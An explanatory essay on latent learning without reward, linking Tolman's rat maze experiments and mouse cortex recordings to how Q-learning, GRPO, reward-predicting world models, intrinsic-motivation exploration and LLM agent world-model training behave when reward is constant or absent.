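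Behaviourist theories allowed such an explanation. Ormrod notes that Clark Hull, a leading behaviourist, distinguished habit strength from drive and incentive. In a theory of this kind, food can raise the incentive immediately, while the habits were formed earlier, on the days without a food reward. *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps* (Jensen, 2006) reviewed 48 introductory psychology textbooks and found that they often wrongly presented the experiments as unequivocal proof that learning needs no reinforcement, and wrongly stated that behavioural theories could not account for the results.

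The jump on day 12 therefore shows that the rats had learned about the maze before they found food in it, but not that they had learned without any reward.

### What the rats learned

Tolman argued that rats form a "cognitive map" of their surroundings. A map would explain the jump, since a rat that knows the layout can plan a route as soon as it knows where the food is. A successor representation would also explain it and requires less knowledge than a map. For each place, it stores how often the animal can expect to visit every other place from there, with later visits counting for less. The rat can learn these entries without reward. Suppose the rat always walks from the start through two rooms to the end. At a discount factor of 0.9, the start's entry for the end is 0.9³, or about 0.73. When food worth 1 appears at the end, the value of the start becomes 0.73 without another run.

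The entries do depend on how the rat behaved while it was learning them. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* applies this idea to experiments where the kind of exposure mattered. For example, H. W. Karn and N. L. Munn compared rats that explored a maze before any reward with rats that only got used to confinement, and the design of this first phase strongly affected how the animals later learned with reward. What an animal learns without reward therefore depends on what its actions let it see, as it does for a Bayesian agent, and not just on how much time it spends.

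The strongest behavioural evidence for a map was an experiment that Tolman, B. F. Ritchie and D. Kalish published in 1946. They trained rats to follow an indirect path to food, then blocked it and offered 18 other alleys. Ormrod reports that the rats most often chose an alley that led towards the food. But *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, a meta-analysis of later attempts, finds that the result replicates poorly and that there is little evidence that rats take such shortcuts. It also reports that the only light in the room was a lamp behind the food. A rat could have headed for the lamp without a map. These problems weaken the evidence for maps but do not affect the evidence from the day 12 jump.

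Rats also learn what reward to expect when the reward stays the same. In an experiment by M. H. Elliott that Ormrod describes, one group of rats ran a maze for bran mash, which they liked, and another ran it for sunflower seeds. On day ten, Elliott switched the first group to seeds. Those rats then slowed down and ran more slowly than the rats that had always received seeds, because they had learned to expect something better while their reward was constant.

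### Brain recordings from unrewarded mice

Neuroscientists can now look for learning in brain activity without waiting for performance to improve. Zhong and colleagues recorded up to 90,000 neurons at a time in the visual cortex of mice for *Unsupervised pretraining in biological neural networks* (*Nature*, 2025). Some mice learned tasks in which pictures predicted a reward, while others saw the same pictures without any reward.

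The visual cortex changed as the mice learned the tasks. Most of the same changes appeared in the unrewarded mice, which suggests that reward did not drive those changes. They were strongest in areas next to the primary visual cortex, on the side nearer the middle of the brain. One signal, in areas further forward, appeared only in the mice that learned a task, and it rose as a reward approached.

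Zhong and colleagues then found that mice that had already seen the pictures without reward learned a later task faster than mice that had not. The experiment follows the same logic as Tolman and Honzik's, but Zhong and colleagues also directly observed the neural changes that came before the later task.

Hidden rewards are also less of a problem here. The mice may have enjoyed running, but if they enjoyed it equally whichever picture was shown, that reward could not have taught them to tell the pictures apart. In the rats' maze, a better route brought the exit closer, which could have rewarded the rats for learning the route.

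The study found that much of what the visual cortex learned about pictures didn't depend on reward, while a signal in the same brain that anticipated reward did. Artificial learners also differ in whether their learning depends on reward, and their code shows exactly which signal drives each update.

### Sorting artificial learners by their updates

Whether a neural network keeps learning under a constant reward depends on the error or score used to update its weights. The table groups some common designs by which error or score they use.

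| Learner | What its updates depend on | Effect of a constant reward |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | errors in predicted reward | all values settle at the same number |
| Group-relative policy training | differences in reward between attempts | no attempt counts as better than another |
| Model of reward and value only | errors in predicted reward and value | a single internal state is enough |
| World model of observations | errors in predicted observations | learning continues |
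| Predictor with an internal reward | differences in prediction score | learning continues while scores differ |

Under a constant reward of 1, the values that Q-learning stores settle at the same number in every room, which is 10 at a discount factor of 0.9. A room with a single action, which leaves the agent where it is, shows how this happens. At a learning rate of 0.1, each visit changes the room's value v by

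0.1 × (1 + 0.9v − v) = 0.1 × (1 − 0.1v).

The change is zero when v is 10. If v starts at 0, it reaches 0.96 after 10 visits, 6.3 after 100, and practically 10 after 1,000.

Before the values settle, they differ between rooms only because the agent has visited some rooms more often than others. An agent that moved towards higher values would prefer familiar rooms, though they give no more reward. If the values started at 20, they would fall towards 10, and the agent would prefer unfamiliar rooms instead. UCBZero uses high starting values in a similar way to explore without reward.

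Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common way to train language models by reinforcement learning, doesn't store values at all. The model makes several attempts at the same task, and each attempt receives an advantage:

advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) / (the group's standard deviation).

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative advantage less likely. If two of eight attempts earn a reward of 1 and the others earn 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each success then has an advantage of 1.73, and each failure has an advantage of −0.58. If all eight attempts earn the same reward, the numerator (the reward minus the average) is 0 for each. The standard deviation is also 0, so programmers usually add a tiny number to the denominator, and every advantage is then 0.

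This happens often, even when the reward could vary. If a model solves a task 1% of the time, all eight attempts fail in 92% of groups, and the model learns nothing from those groups. The attempts may have contained a lot of information, such as which doors were locked, but the advantage formula uses only the rewards.

The usual GRPO objective also includes a penalty for moving away from an earlier version of the model. When every advantage is 0, only this penalty still updates the model. A model that had already changed under a varying reward would then move back towards its earlier behaviour, and could lose what it had learned.

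### Models that predict only reward and value

Learning a model of the environment does not by itself solve the problem. DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero, for example, plans with a learned model, but trains that model to predict rewards, values and the program's choice of moves, not what the board or screen will look like.

A simplified model of this kind has three parts. An encoder turns each observation into a list of numbers, called a latent state. A dynamics network predicts the next latent state from the current one and the action. Two further networks read the expected reward and value from the latent state. If the reward is always c, training minimises

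(predicted reward − c)² + (predicted value − c/(1 − γ))².

The encoder can give every observation the same latent state, the dynamics network can return that state after every action, and the last two networks can each output a fixed number. The model then has zero prediction error, but its latent state is the same whether a lamp is lit or dark. Researchers call this representational collapse.

The network need not collapse. Its random starting weights may already separate lit lamps from dark ones, and training may preserve this difference. But if the network lost the difference or got the effect of the switch wrong, there would be no training error to correct it. Adding MuZero's third target would hardly help, because planning gives no reason to prefer one move over another when all moves have the same value.

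Collapse can also be partial. If the reward depends on the lamp but not on the colour of the walls, the model has to represent the lamp and can leave out the walls. This is efficient while the task stays the same, but it becomes a problem if a later reward depends on the walls.

*world2vec* (Schmidt, Gonzalez Laiz and colleagues, 2026) compares how well its own reward-free model and two systems that learn with reward, TD-MPC2 and DreamerV3, predict their environments. A prediction passed if the latent state predicted for one second ahead was closer to the true future than to any of 512 wrong alternatives. TD-MPC2 passed 12% of the time, DreamerV3 53%, and the best version of world2vec 71%. A random guess would pass about 0.2% of the time.

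TD-MPC2 still scored 911 out of 1,000 on swinging up a pendulum and 894 on balancing a pole on a cart. World2vec scored 826 and 232. A system therefore doesn't need a model that predicts well to collect a lot of reward, and having one doesn't guarantee good control.

However, Schmidt and colleagues tested every model on data from random actions. World2vec had trained on data of that kind, while TD-MPC2 and DreamerV3 had trained on data from their own increasingly skilled behaviour, so some of the gap may come from this mismatch and not from the use of reward. TD-MPC2 and DreamerV3 also train on more than reward and value, so the experiment doesn't test complete collapse.

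### Predicting observations instead

When a world model has to reproduce its observations, collapsing different observations into one latent state increases its error. Suppose half of the images show a lit lamp, with a brightness of 1, and half show a dark one, with a brightness of 0. A model with only one latent state does best by guessing 0.5 every time, which gives an average squared error of 0.25. A model that distinguishes the two can reduce the error to 0, so training favours it whatever the reward is.

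Many recent world models predict the next latent state instead of reproducing images, because predicting every pixel takes computation that control may not need. This makes collapse possible again in a different form, even when the reward varies. If the encoder maps every image to the same point, the next latent state is always that point, so the model can predict it perfectly.

Designers prevent this by adding another requirement. One version of world2vec must distinguish the true future from wrong ones, which is impossible if all latent states are identical. *Fast LeWorldModel* (Gao and Xu, 2026) uses a penalty that spreads the latent states into a bell-shaped cloud. A Bayesian agent like AIXI needs no such addition, because its hypotheses must assign probabilities to the observations themselves.

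Gao and Xu train their model on recorded observations and actions, without any reward. Afterwards, a user supplies an image of the goal, which serves the same purpose as a reward function supplied after exploration. The planner tries many sequences of actions in the model and picks one whose predicted final state is close to the latent state of the goal image. On four tasks, including pushing a block and moving a robot arm, the system reached the goal 90.5% of the time on average, compared with 85.8% for the model it builds on.

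Collecting the data is a separate problem. Gao and Xu use existing recordings, and Schmidt and colleagues collect their data by taking random actions. An agent that has to gather its own data needs a reason to go to informative places.

### Twenty-four reasons to explore

Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, compared 24 such reasons in a single system based on DreamerV3. All are intrinsic rewards, and they fall into three families:

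- Nine curiosity rewards pay for prediction errors, uncertainty or improvements in prediction.
- Four entropy rewards pay for visiting rarely seen states.
- Eleven competency rewards pay for behaviour with distinct and reliable effects.

The agent learned a world model from everything it experienced and an exploration policy from the intrinsic reward. The environment also had a task reward, which trained a separate predictor and task policy. Keller and colleagues blocked the signals from this training, so the task reward couldn't change the world model or the exploration policy. The intrinsic reward affected the world model only by influencing which experiences the agent collected.

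This is close to the situation of a Bayesian agent with a constant reward. All 24 versions had the same rule for learning about the world and differed only in how they acted, so any difference in what they learned had to come from their data.

To evaluate the models, Keller and colleagues trained the task policy entirely inside the world model, on imagined sequences of 15 steps, and then tested it in the real environment. They call this zero-shot control because the agent has not yet practised the task. The method still needs some reward information, because the predictor has to learn which states the task rewards.

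On 25 simulated movement tasks, such as making a two-legged figure walk, agents explored for a million steps and received measurements of their own joints. Many of the intrinsic rewards led to the same performance as training on the task reward throughout. In Craftax, a game in which players gather resources and craft tools, agents explored for five million steps and saw only images. The best method reached only 51% of the performance of an agent that trained on the task reward, and many of the entropy and competency rewards did no better than random actions.

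Keller and colleagues attribute the drop to the structure of the game. A player needs wood before a pickaxe and a pickaxe before stone, so the agent has to discover long chains of actions and remember what it has done. Images alone do not explain the drop, because intrinsic rewards also worked well on image-based walking tasks.

A robot arm that explored a simulated kitchen with no task reward also left gaps in its data. One method opened the microwave on every attempt. No method could open the hinged cabinet, and only one turned on the bottom burner, 20% of the time. A model can predict accurately what happens where the arm has been and still be useless for the cabinet.

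Several of the curiosity rewards resemble the expected information gain of a knowledge-seeking agent. The simplest, Disagreement, trains five networks to predict what happens next and rewards the agent for going where their predictions differ. The networks correspond to the hypotheses that a Bayesian agent has not yet ruled out. Averaged over nine tests of later learning, Disagreement improved performance by 19.8 percentage points, where 100% is the score of a fully trained agent. A reward for plain prediction error improved it by 17.7 points, and a more elaborate estimate of information gain by only 10.7.

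A reward for prediction error fails when the environment contains unpredictable noise, like the random tile that trapped two knowledge-seeking agents in AIXIjs. None of the environments in this comparison centred on such noise, so the results don't refute the argument for information gain.

### Learning the game before playing it

The knowledge an agent gains without task reward may help it more in learning a task later than in performing the task immediately. Keller and colleagues kept the agents' world models and recorded experience, reset everything specific to the task, and then trained the agents on Craftax with its reward for 500,000 steps. The best agent reached a score of 15.8. An agent trained from scratch reached 5.9 and would have needed about 3.1 million steps to match the best agent.

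The researchers describe this as a sixfold reduction in steps, but they leave out the five million steps of exploration that came first. If Craftax were the only task, training on its reward from the start would take fewer steps in total. Exploration without reward is worthwhile when one model is used for several tasks, or when reward is harder to obtain than experience.

The best method in this test, Never Give Up, rewards the agent for reaching states that are new both within the current episode and over its lifetime. Keller and colleagues think this gives the agent a kind of memory that its world model lacks.

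More training inside the Craftax model before any practice improved the task policy's first attempts up to a point, but the policy then learned less from real practice. The researchers suggest that the model was accurate about familiar states but poor about the states the agent would need to reach next, so extra training in the model committed the policy to what the model already covered. A Bayesian agent faces a similar limit, because it has no guarantee of accurately predicting the results of actions it does not take.

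### Language models that predict the results of their actions

Language-model agents carry out tasks by writing commands and reading the replies. Most of them learn from a reward at the end that indicates only whether they succeeded. But each reply shows what the last command did, so an agent can learn from the replies without knowing whether it was doing well.

*Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) turns this idea into a training stage, called RWML, that comes before any task reward. The model first attempts a set of tasks and records every command and reply. It then predicts each reply from the command and what came before. For example, if the command is to go to a side table, the model has to predict what it will find there. A separate network compares the meanings of the predicted and real replies, and the model receives a reward of 1 if they are close enough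 and 0 otherwise.

The researchers tested the method on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, and on τ²-Bench, in which the model acts as a customer service agent. The table shows the percentage of tasks that the models completed. (The two tests used different base models.)

| Training | ALFWorld | τ²-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| none | 13.0 | 31.9 |
| copying the replies word for word | 2.8 | 27.9 |
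| RWML | 32.6 | 38.8 |
| task reward only | 81.0 | 38.0 |
| copying, then task reward | 80.4 | 40.3 |
| RWML, then task reward | 87.9 | 43.7 |

Without any task reward, RWML more than doubled the success rate on ALFWorld, and on τ²-Bench it did about as well as training on the task reward. It worked best when followed by training on the task reward. Models trained this way scored 6.9 points higher on ALFWorld and 5.7 points higher on τ²-Bench than models trained only on the task reward.

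The second row shows that learning to reproduce the replies exactly made the models worse at acting, and on ALFWorld it almost destroyed their ability. The same network predicts replies and chooses commands, so training it to predict can damage the weights it uses to choose. A Bayesian agent like AIXI doesn't have this problem, because better predictions never interfere with its planning.

RWML uses no task reward, but it still trains with GRPO on a reward that the system generates itself. The zero-advantage problem therefore returns. If all of the model's predictions of a reply are right, or all are wrong, they score alike and the model learns nothing from that reply. The researchers discard most of the examples that are too easy, which also removes many of the cases where all the predictions score alike.

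A Bayesian agent's posterior changes the most after a reply it considered unlikely. RWML, however, trains the model only on the scores of its own guesses, so if no guess comes close to the real reply, that reply has no effect on the model.

Goals also influenced the data, because the model collected them while attempting the training tasks and so mostly encountered parts of the environment that mattered for such tasks. An agent that wandered with no task might have learned less that was useful.

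RWML builds on early experience, an approach that Kai Zhang and colleagues introduced in *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025). Their agent starts from recordings of an expert. At each point in a recording, it also tries its own actions and observes what happens. The agent then learns without a reward. In one version, it learns to predict these results. In another, it learns from written explanations of why the expert's action was better.

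*Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* quotes the original ALFWorld scores and repeats the experiment. In the original, imitating the expert alone solved 78.1% of tasks of a familiar kind and 64.1% of unfamiliar ones. Adding predictions raised these figures to 82.8% and 70.3%, and adding explanations raised them to 82.0% and 71.1%. In the repeat, imitation alone scored higher, at 84.9% and 77.6%. Predictions added less than one point to either figure, while explanations raised the score on unfamiliar tasks by 4.7 points and lowered it on familiar ones by one point. The benefit of learning from results is therefore less certain when the agent already has good examples to copy.

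### Where reward is still necessary

An agent can predict the result of an action without knowing whether that result is good. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses separate networks for prediction and evaluation. The world model learns from real commands and replies to predict what each command would do. The critic learns from the final reward to estimate the probability of success from any situation. To compare commands, the system predicts the reply to each one, and the critic rates the outcome.

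In one test on ALFWorld, the agent wrote four possible commands at each step. It completed 56.9% of tasks when it followed the majority and 66.4% when it chose the command with the best predicted outcome. It completed 61.7% when an untrained world model made the predictions, and 70.4% when it could see the real outcomes. The predictions were almost perfect when the environment's reply followed from what the agent had already seen, but only 26% were exact when the reply revealed something new.

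Gao and colleagues then used these ratings to train the agent itself. Its success rate rose from 63.5% with ordinary training to 87.5% on ALFWorld, and from 39.3% to 52.9% on the harder ScienceWorld tasks.

A constant final reward would affect the two networks differently. If every attempt counted as a success, the critic would soon give every situation a success probability of 1, and no command would look better than another. The world model would keep learning what the commands do, because its errors are in predicting the replies, but the agent would have no use for this knowledge until the reward changed.

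### An ideal agent in Tolman's maze

The same separation lets us work out what a Bayesian agent would do in Tolman and Honzik's experiment. Suppose the maze has ten junctions, each with one correct turn and one dead end. The agent starts with 10 bits of uncertainty about the layout and loses one bit at each junction it passes, whether or not the maze contains food.

The outcome on day 11 depends on the agent's beliefs about food. If food has a probability of zero under every hypothesis, the agent cannot update when the first piece appears. The design therefore works only for an agent whose reward has been constant so far and that considers a change possible.

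Suppose instead that the agent thinks food might one day appear at the exit, but nowhere else. It then has a reason to head for the exit as soon as it knows the way. It would make almost no errors from the second day on, so its behavior would show its learning all along, and its errors would not drop suddenly on day 12.

A jump requires a different prior. If the agent thinks that food is as likely to turn up in any dead end as at the exit, it has good reason to keep looking into dead ends, and an observer would count these visits as errors. Once the agent finds food at the exit and expects it to stay there, it takes all ten correct turns on the next run. This matches what the late-fed rats did. They may have made some of their wrong turns in the first ten days while searching for food.

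A successor representation, or a weak reward at the exit, can produce the same jump, so the match is not evidence that rats apply Bayes' rule. The experiments also do not reveal an animal's prior or all of its motives. Rats may explore because exploring is rewarding in itself, as it seems to be for young children. Keller and colleagues cite an experiment in which preschoolers preferred to play with a toy when they could not yet tell how it worked. An animal that explores for its own sake resembles a knowledge-seeking agent more than a reward maximiser with nothing to gain.

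Neural networks are easier to inspect than animals, but they differ from an ideal agent in other ways. They have no explicit set of hypotheses, they can forget, and they may never find the best prediction that their data allow. When a network does poorly in Craftax, the cause may be the data, the model or the planning. An ideal agent's beliefs, however, are determined by its prior, its history and Bayes' rule. Results from networks therefore can't overturn the proof that a constant reward leaves the Bayesian update intact.

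The experiments are more informative about how useful an agent's learning is. The sample bounds for reward-free exploration describe the hardest environments of a given size, so they are of little use for predicting how agents will do with walking robots or household chores. In those settings, agents that had learned without task reward often started well ahead once a reward was introduced, provided they had already visited the places the new task required.
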